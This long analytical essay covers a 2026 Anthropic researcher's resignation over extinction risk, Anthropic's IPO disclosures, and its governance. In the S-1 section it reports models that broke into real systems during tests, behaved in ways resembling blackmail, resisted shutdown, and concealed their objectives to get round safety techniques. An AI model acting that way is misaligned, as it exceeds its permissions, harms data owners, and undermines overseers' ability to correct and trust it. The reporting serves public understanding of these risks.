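*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces all seven of Coxon's posts. Coxon wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound sensible in the press "express fear privately". He thought many people at OpenAI kept building it because they had not really absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build it first.

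Coxon objected to the second half of that reasoning, calling it a "hubristic gamble" that a private company had no right to start. He thought AI companies in the US might agree on a slower pace, but that preventing a global race might take a step as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by urging other researchers to demand different conditions instead of just carrying on with their work.

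Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected it to, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Leike had complained about things that had already happened to his team, so OpenAI could have addressed his complaint by giving the team more computing power. Anthropic could only have addressed Coxon's concern by leaving the race or getting everyone to slow down.

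Leaving cost him money, because Anthropic employees come to own their shares only after six months and he left two months too early to receive any. He kept his shares in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, which could benefit from damage to Anthropic, but he attacked OpenAI in the same posts. He may also have gained from the attention, but he can hardly have planned on it, since similar resignations had attracted far less. He could also have waited two months for his shares and attracted just as much. Because he gave up money to leave, his resignation is good evidence that he believed what he wrote.

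### "Greater than 10%"

Other people had left with similar warnings. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned and wrote in his letter that "the world is in peril". Coxon's resignation was different because senior colleagues who were staying agreed with him in public.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and that "the more senior the employee, the more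 concerned they are".

Hubinger's estimate is clearer than Amodei's 10–25% because it has a deadline and refers only to everyone dying, but it is still a personal guess. Many headlines left out Hubinger's statement that the risk from current models is low. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) explains that he was concerned about future systems capable of recursive self-improvement.

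In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport treated the reply as a threat. Hubinger was warning people, but Newport's reaction shows why an executive might prefer softer language.

Some people suspected a publicity stunt before Anthropic's public offering. State of AI answers that no bank preparing to sell a company's shares wants that company's head of alignment science to announce that there is no plan. This is convincing about the timing, but less so about the general charge that talk of danger makes AI companies look powerful, which could be true even if nobody planned the week's events.

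### Why this warning spread

By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Some reports treated this as the number of people who saw it, but one person can view a post several times. The singer Sheryl Crow joined the discussion. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

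The blogger paddo attributes the size of Coxon's audience to the replies from inside Anthropic, which turned one person's claim into something closer to an official disclosure. Lichtenberg (2026) gives a political explanation in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Hardly anyone was campaigning against data centres when Leike resigned, but by September 2026 at least 71% of Americans in two polls opposed having one built nearby, so many people already disliked the industry. Lichtenberg also describes cascades, in which people come to believe a claim because they keep hearing it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

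All these explanations are plausible, but the record isn't enough to tell them apart, because the replies, the hostility to data centres and the news of escaped models came in the same few months.

The publicity was also partly organised. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his thread, so he had evidently arranged it beforehand. Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out around the same time. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) suspects that Coxon also asked safety groups to share his posts. Lambert regards this as normal practice, thinks Coxon is sincere, and doubts that anyone involved expected such an enormous response.

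### How executives and investors answered

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" two days before Coxon resigned. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, publicly asked himself "if things are moving too fast" only hours before the resignation, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Coxon therefore wasn't the first insider to voice such concerns that week, and he wasn't solely responsible for what executives said next.

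On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Musk shared it an hour later, writing "Dario is right". *Elon Musk and Sam Altman Agree With Anthropic Boss* (James, 2026) reported that Altman also agreed and promised to match Amodei's commitment to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". The next day Amodei told CBS News that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks, which supports Coxon's complaint about how executives talk to the press. According to paddo, Amodei also told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

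They agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon thought a temporary ban on more capable models might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. For paddo, this meant that the agreement required no sacrifice. That is a little harsh, because letting outsiders inspect unreleased models is a real burden on a company, and Altman's promise gave critics something to hold him to. But accepting outside scrutiny is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to stop.

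In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders had been working on it before Coxon resigned, and it has not become law.

Investors had ample warning about existential risk. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) presented them with a mock prospectus that called the end of civilisation "an acceptable cost" of the company's noble mission. Anthropic still listed its shares ten weeks after the resignation and ended the first day worth about $1.76 trillion. A risk that would make every investment worthless gives an investor little reason to avoid any particular one, as with the choice between AI shares and government bonds.

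### What engineers believe

Hubinger and Marks are not a representative sample of the field. The 5% median mentioned earlier comes from a broader survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023. The 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those contacted, had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Different groups of respondents answered different versions of the question about extinction.

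| What the researchers estimated | Median answer |
|---|---|
| The chance that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% |
| The chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |

The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Mentioning loss of control probably raised the median by bringing a vivid possibility to mind. Even researchers who know the subject well are partly influenced by how such a question is worded. The survey also predates nearly everything that frightened Coxon, and most people who publish at AI conferences have never worked at a leading AI company.

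More recent evidence from the companies is about what staff expect AI to be capable of. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) found that 91% of the Anthropic employees who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Someone who expects such discoveries may not be afraid of AI at all. No survey from 2026 seems to have asked a proper sample of AI companies' staff about extinction.

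The July statement doesn't show how widely engineers share Coxon's views. Its roughly 1,337 signers were a minority across the industry, since Anthropic alone now has more than 5,000 employees. Signers could also want the option of slowing down without expecting a catastrophe. Lambert says a substantial group at the leading companies shares Coxon's views, but he isn't sure it's a majority.

Lambert also doubts that insiders are the best judges. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, and says people at the companies, above all Anthropic, work with "a religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. He thinks they underestimate how much human decisions about people and resources will slow recursive self-improvement. But he concedes that many of them bet on this technology early and have forecast its progress better than he has. Anthropic also recruits people who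 already fear AI, so agreement among its staff partly reflects whom it hires.

### Does the money keep people quiet?

In late October 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders were splitting $200 billion almost evenly. Amodei had written in January that all of them had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. On those figures, each would give away about $23 billion and keep nearly $6 billion. Amodei also wrote that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match their gifts.

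The pledges suggest that the founders care about more than being rich. They don't show that anyone fears AI, since a person who thought it harmless could make the same pledge. They also give an altruist another reason to want the company to grow, because a higher share price means more money for good causes.

A pledge can make it harder for employees to leave. Suppose a researcher will receive $4 million in shares over the next two years if she stays. She has pledged half of them, and the company will match that half dollar for dollar.

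| If she leaves now | She loses | Her charities lose |
|---|---|---|
| Without a pledge | $4 million | $0 |
| With a matched pledge | $2 million | $4 million |

The pledge halves her selfish reason to stay and gives her an unselfish one that is twice as large. If she is someone who might resign over the fate of humanity, the unselfish reason may matter more to her. She can tell herself, perhaps correctly, that staying pays for safety research.

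Once an employee can sell her shares, the effect reverses. Someone with several million dollars in the bank can afford to resign and say why, so the flotation may eventually lead to more departures like Coxon's. The company's leaders seem worried about how the money affects their staff. In *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, Fore relays reports that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted he would not be happy. It is a good question, but some applicants pay more than $4,000 for interview coaching and can learn which answer the company wants.

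Some of the money from Anthropic's IPO may go to the company's critics. In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that the IPO could deliver $156 billion to charity, and reports that some employees plan to give to groups close to effective altruism. Shultz objects that this lets a small circle of rich people with peculiar moral theories decide what the world needs.

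This wealth could also make criticism of Anthropic awkward. Tallinn estimates that the world spends no more than $1 billion a year on AI safety, and 1% of $156 billion would exceed that. A nonprofit that took such money would be free to attack Anthropic, since a completed gift can't be taken back. But it would probably hope for another gift the next year from people whose wealth depends on Anthropic's share price. The wealth can therefore tie employees to the company and fund its critics, while making those critics more careful about what they say.

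### The break with Anthropic, and the "race to the top"

On 19 November, the day of the flotation, Coxon spoke to more than 100 people who had gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the movement that had supplied most of its early staff. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

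Hardly anyone accuses Anthropic of being the most careless developer, but a careful company in the lead may still be the first to build something it can't control. Anthropic's reputation for caution may also reassure people who would otherwise object, and attract researchers who would refuse to work anywhere else, as it attracted Coxon.

The split had been growing for months. In January, Amodei wrote that others would build powerful AI regardless. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi read this as a commitment to racing and sided with several critics from the safety community, including Kokotajlo. But not everyone in that community left. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave up a job at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Moskovitz funds, to help design Claude's character.

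A spokesperson answered the critics by telling Nolan that Anthropic had sought to create "a race to the top on safety". The argument is that if a careful company succeeds commercially, customers and recruits will expect the same care from its rivals, who will have to copy it. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and Altman matched Amodei's promise about evaluators within hours.

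Rivals copy what customers and recruits can see, and they can drop it when it becomes a burden. In February, Anthropic itself gave up its pledge to pause because its competitors were moving ahead, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a race to the top. A company's success also gives its rivals another reason to hurry.

Whether Anthropic makes the world safer depends on how these effects compare. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 20% without the company, and its example cuts this to 15% by making every developer more careful. If the extra competition also leaves less time for safety work and raises the risk by a third, the risk returns to 20%. Hubinger and Coxon could agree about the danger and about nearly everything that happens inside Anthropic, but still disagree about whether to work there because one thinks the first effect is slightly larger and the other thinks the second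 is.

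## Existential risk in Anthropic's stock market flotation

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026, a little over three weeks before Coxon joined the protest outside its headquarters. Its leaders and staff had talked about extinction for years in essays, interviews and posts on X, but now anyone who bought shares could sue the company over how it described the danger.

### What the law adds to a warning

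A private company takes a much greater legal risk when it writes about the future in a prospectus than on its blog. Someone who loses money by believing a false blog post can sue for fraud, but usually has to prove that the company meant to deceive. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a flotation can sue if the registration statement contains an important falsehood or leaves out an important fact. They don't have to prove that anyone lied, and the company can't defend itself by showing that it was careful. The company's directors, the officers who sign the statement and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they checked the facts properly. Anthropic had 22 such banks, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

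If Anthropic's shares had fallen from the offer price of $83 to $50 because of a danger it had left out of its prospectus, the buyers of 980 million shares could have claimed up to $33 a share, or $32 billion in total.

A company faces no penalty for warning of a danger that never arrives, so its lawyers list every risk they can think of. The list protects the company because investors can hardly complain that nobody told them. In September, The State of AI argued that Anthropic could discuss existential risk with unusually few consequences until it had to describe the danger in a signed filing. This is only half right, because the filing made it riskier to play the danger down but, if anything, safer to warn about it than to keep quiet.

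The mere mention of extinction in Anthropic's list of risks is poor evidence of what its executives believe. The details are more informative, partly because courts have ruled that a company can mislead investors by calling something a possibility when it has already happened, which gives companies a reason to report their accidents. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models got into other organisations' real systems without permission during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

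### Ninety-three pages of risk

Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing of more than 250 pages. Mills puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, about four and a half times the length of Meta's. Length alone proves little, though, because the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words, and few people think quantum computers threaten humanity.

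Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential ..." without enough safeguards and oversight, particularly if people misuse it, turn it into a weapon or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also acknowledges that this concern exists "within our organization". The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) had reported the wording from a draft in September, so it wasn't a last-minute response to the protests.

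The passages about AI models' behaviour follow the argument for existential risk quite closely. Anthropic writes that models, including its own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist shutdown. It says its models have also become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It adds that increasingly autonomous systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

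Anthropic's models also write a large share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", so a misaligned model could undermine that research or introduce weaknesses into the training of its successors. Anthropic can't fully trust a model's findings about how to measure alignment unless it can tell whether that model is aligned.

Anthropic warns that a catastrophe could exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. A risk section is meant to tell shareholders how they might lose money, so many of the warnings end with harm to Anthropic itself, however minor that seems beside extinction. For example, a serious accident with any company's AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that "could adversely affect our business".

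### Candid or played down?

Mills calls the filing "unusually candid" and its risk factors the wildest in the history of flotations. Mowshowitz says Anthropic mentioned existential risk in it only briefly and in the passive voice, while trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

They judge the filing differently because they compare it with different things. It is extraordinary for a prospectus, but mild compared with what Anthropic's own staff had written in September, when Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The statement that AI "could" pose an existential risk is accurate whether the chance is one in four or one in a million. An investor who agrees with Andreessen could read it and buy the shares without changing their views.

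Mowshowitz's more serious complaint is about the business plan. As he reads it, Anthropic tells investors that it aims for recursive self-improvement ("closing the loop") and will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. Anthropic also warns in its risk factors that AI's contribution to its research could push progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". If his reading is right, Anthropic is selling shares in a plan whose success is one of the risks it lists.

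A week after the first filing, Anthropic added a more specific warning. In an amendment of 2 November, quoted by Rijo, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Outsiders can check that claim later, which they can't do with a statement that AI "could" be dangerous. But the claim is also good news for investors who aren't afraid of the risk, since a company whose research is about to speed up should beat its competitors. Like Aschenbrenner's essay, it is both a warning and a sales pitch. Securities law provides no way to separate the two, because it requires only that a statement be true and complete.

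### Five classes of shares

If Anthropic is right about the danger, it matters who at the company can decide to stop. The company calls its structure "novel", and the flotation gave it five classes of ordinary shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains the classes, and the cover of the S-1 adds the terms of Class E.

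| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
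| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The first protection is the company's legal form. Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance profit against the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Google's 2004 prospectus also included a promise, "Don't Be Evil", but it wasn't legally binding. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, explains the difference in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). When Musk bid far more for Twitter than its advisers thought it was worth, the directors had a duty to accept, even if they thought he would be a bad owner. A public benefit corporation's directors have more freedom to refuse.

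That freedom helps directors who want to put safety first but does little to make other directors do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike the balance, so people without shares cannot enforce it.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has a more direct power, because it chooses most of the directors. It has five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic and elect their own successors. Four were in office when the company filed:

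- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to work at GiveWell;
- Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on security.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good body for governing a company, but not like one for AI safety.

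*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists four trust-elected seats on a board of seven in early October, but one of the four had been empty since May. The trust therefore had no majority among the directors in office. It had chosen three of the six, and the CEO could break a tie.

The founders' single Class F share lets them elect the remaining directors and decide almost all other shareholder votes. Issuing new shares can't dilute it. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, which together make up roughly 9% of the company, and they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg writes that they could give away 98% and still control the vote. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven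 founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which make it harder for a hostile buyer to replace the board quickly.

### How to overrule the trust

When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, its lawyers explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would increase over time. The lawyers presented this as a failsafe, which is reasonable, since trustees can make terrible decisions too. But investors who disliked the trustees' decisions could also have used it.

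*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised this problem while the exact terms were still secret. As of early October 2026, loops was still asking Anthropic to publish the trust agreement. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) call the shareholders' power a "kill switch". They study "mission guardians", bodies that can put a company's mission above its investors' wishes. Fortune (2026) counts only three companies that have ever had one: OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's, where it failed badly.

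The flotation seems to have moved the power to overrule the trust from outside investors to people inside the company. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees can overrule it if they act together. Overruling the trust may be one of the "limited matters" for which Anthropic created Class E.

### Who could stop a dangerous model?

If tests suggested that a new Claude model was hiding its objectives and Amodei wanted to release it anyway, public shareholders couldn't stop him. Anthropic says in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" on which shareholders vote. The other founders could try to persuade him, but their special share elects only a minority of the directors.

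That leaves the directors chosen by the trust, who have the votes to forbid the release or dismiss Amodei if all their seats are filled. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an article on who really has a say at the company, reports that the trust can also stop company decisions. Under the charter that loops examined, this power seems less direct. Anthropic must tell the trustees in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and the trustees can then work through the directors to block them. It isn't clear that an ordinary release to customers would count as one of these actions.

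The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the CEO of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both probably know a lot about risk in large organisations, but they would still depend on Anthropic's managers and researchers to tell them what a model had done in tests. OpenAI's directors had the same problem in 2023. They had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but the staff's threat to leave forced them to take him back within five days. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat, and if Mowshowitz is right, they and the founders could also overrule the trustees by voting.

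The structure works much better in the opposite case, where Amodei wants to hold a model back and investors want the revenue, because no outside shareholder can remove him for doing so. It offers less protection against the founders' mistakes.

The people who control the votes can still face financial pressure. Rijo reports that Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion over the next two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing a payment could put Anthropic in default on other contracts. By Mowshowitz's figures, the company had $131 billion on hand before the flotation, so it could easily afford to hold a model back for a few months, but several years without a competitive model might ruin it.

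Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that "the real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She also wondered whether American companies would rethink their safeguards once Chinese open models answered almost anything.

### The cost of refusing the Pentagon

The federal government had already penalized Anthropic for refusing to agree that the military could use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because such purposes could include mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, according to Nolan, President Trump announced an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

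Anthropic went to court and largely won the first of the two main rulings, which AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates to 27 August. A federal district court found that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. But in September a divided panel of the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

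According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its S-1 that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Customers might delay purchases, avoid its products or demand extra protection in their contracts. Nolan also lists nationalisation among the company's political risks.

This refusal comes closer than almost anything else Anthropic has done to showing that the company will give up money for its belief in existential risk. Anthropic could have accepted the military's terms and kept a very large customer, and Google signed a Pentagon contract that year. Anthropic must have expected to lose some business, though it may not have expected an order from the president. It may have gained some goodwill among employees and the public, but it would have been reckless to count on that making up for the damage. Still, the refusal is evidence of principles about surveillance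 and weapons, which a person can hold without expecting AI to cause extinction. Of these issues, autonomous weapons are the most relevant to losing control of AI.

Some of the costs to shareholders also appear in Anthropic's accounts. The company took a $2 billion charge in the third quarter for matching its employees' donations, which helped turn a profit into an operating loss of $567 million. It also put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic warned of unclear returns on its safety spending. Anthropic disclosed all of this before the sale, and investors bought the shares even though anyone who wanted the company to maximise profits had plenty of reasons to object.

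### What the shares were worth

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The flotation was the largest on record, with 980 million shares sold at $83 each for a total of about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). The price rose 17% on the first day. It fell below $83 within a week, according to Thomas Terrats in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (December 2026). By 4 December it was about 45% above the offer price, Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026).

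The company's reported first-day value of about $1.75 trillion, at $97 a share, implies roughly 18 billion shares. That fits Lichtenberg's statement that the Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares were about 5% of the company.

| When | Share price | Value of 18 billion shares |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| First day's close | about $97 | $1.75 trillion |
| Low point in the first week | below $83 | below $1.5 trillion |
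| 4 December | about $120 | $2.2 trillion |

The $2 trillion valuation talked about before the flotation was therefore a third too high at the offer price, although the shares passed that level within weeks. The $200 billion that the founders were supposedly splitting in October implied a share price of about $119. At $83, their shares were worth $139 billion. The $200 billion figure became roughly right in December.

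The sale set a record despite the warnings of catastrophe and the founders' control of the vote. Investors may not mind such control. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that since 1980 technology companies with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years.

### Pacing the frontier, and a lawsuit about it

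Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower AI development, and Musk and Altman quickly supported it. That month Amodei also warned that within 6 to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. But if one company slows down alone, its rivals can catch up and the danger is barely delayed. Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that AI companies could discuss safety with each other. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for a waiver to work on safety.

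American law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, even for a good cause. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Public statements don't by themselves prove an agreement, since a company may approve of a rival's idea, and even copy it, on its own. But the suit gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a joint slowdown, and executives who are reluctant to slow down can use it as an excuse.

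An antitrust waiver would also be worth a great deal to a company that didn't believe in the danger. Each developer spends enormous sums on computing largely because the others do, so all of them might make more money if they agreed to go slower. Such a company would fit Andreessen's description of "bootleggers", who support restrictions on AI because they stand to profit from them. The US Chamber of Commerce reported in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might let companies share information about dangerous behaviour without letting them agree on how fast to sell new models.

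Mowshowitz interpreted the S-1 to mean that Anthropic would let outside evaluators in but would not otherwise limit the pace of frontier development on its own. On 30 November, five weeks after the filing, Amodei went somewhat further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The company had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

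Anthropic acted alone, so these measures don't depend on an antitrust waiver or on its rivals' good faith. They came 11 days after the flotation, so they couldn't have helped or hurt the sale of the shares.

The training delay may cost Anthropic less than it appears to. The company continued its smaller-scale research, and six weeks without a large training run could free machines for customers or reduce the need to rent computing under short-term contracts. Anthropic spent $5 billion on such contracts in the third quarter, and they cost much more than long-term ones. The pause in releases is probably the larger sacrifice, because it keeps new products off the market while rivals sell theirs. But after losing Fable 5 for 19 days in June, Anthropic has an ordinary commercial reason to fix its filters before the government intervenes again.

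The training delay's effect on the world may be very small. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. A low figure makes sense if other developers keep going and Anthropic makes up some of the lost time. On Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months, six weeks would be a substantial postponement if every developer accepted it. This is the best argument for the agreement that the subscribers' lawsuit would make illegal.

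### A 7% rise on one day

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on 30 November. The rise could mean that investors reward caution, which would support the company's "race to the top".

One day of trading can't show this, because Amodei's essay wasn't the only news. Rumours of a cryptographic breakthrough were also circulating. Anthropic published four papers that day on results Claude had found about encryption meant to resist quantum computers, The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026). Investors may have bought the shares because they thought the company's unreleased models were stronger than they had realised. They could even have taken the delay as a sign of this, since a company has more reason to pause before training a very powerful model.

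It was also only the shares' seventh day of trading. Andrews and Farboodi could compare bond yields around 30 model releases with yields on thousands of random sets of dates. A week of prices is too short for that kind of comparison, and these prices were unusually volatile. A 7% rise was unremarkable for shares that gained more than 45% in the less than two weeks between their first-week low and 4 December.

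The delay's effect on the share price was probably too small to detect. If it postponed all of Anthropic's future profits by six weeks and changed nothing else, an investor who wants a 10% annual return would value the company about 1.1% lower. The shares' 7% rise on 30 November is consistent with investors marking the company down by that much for the delay.
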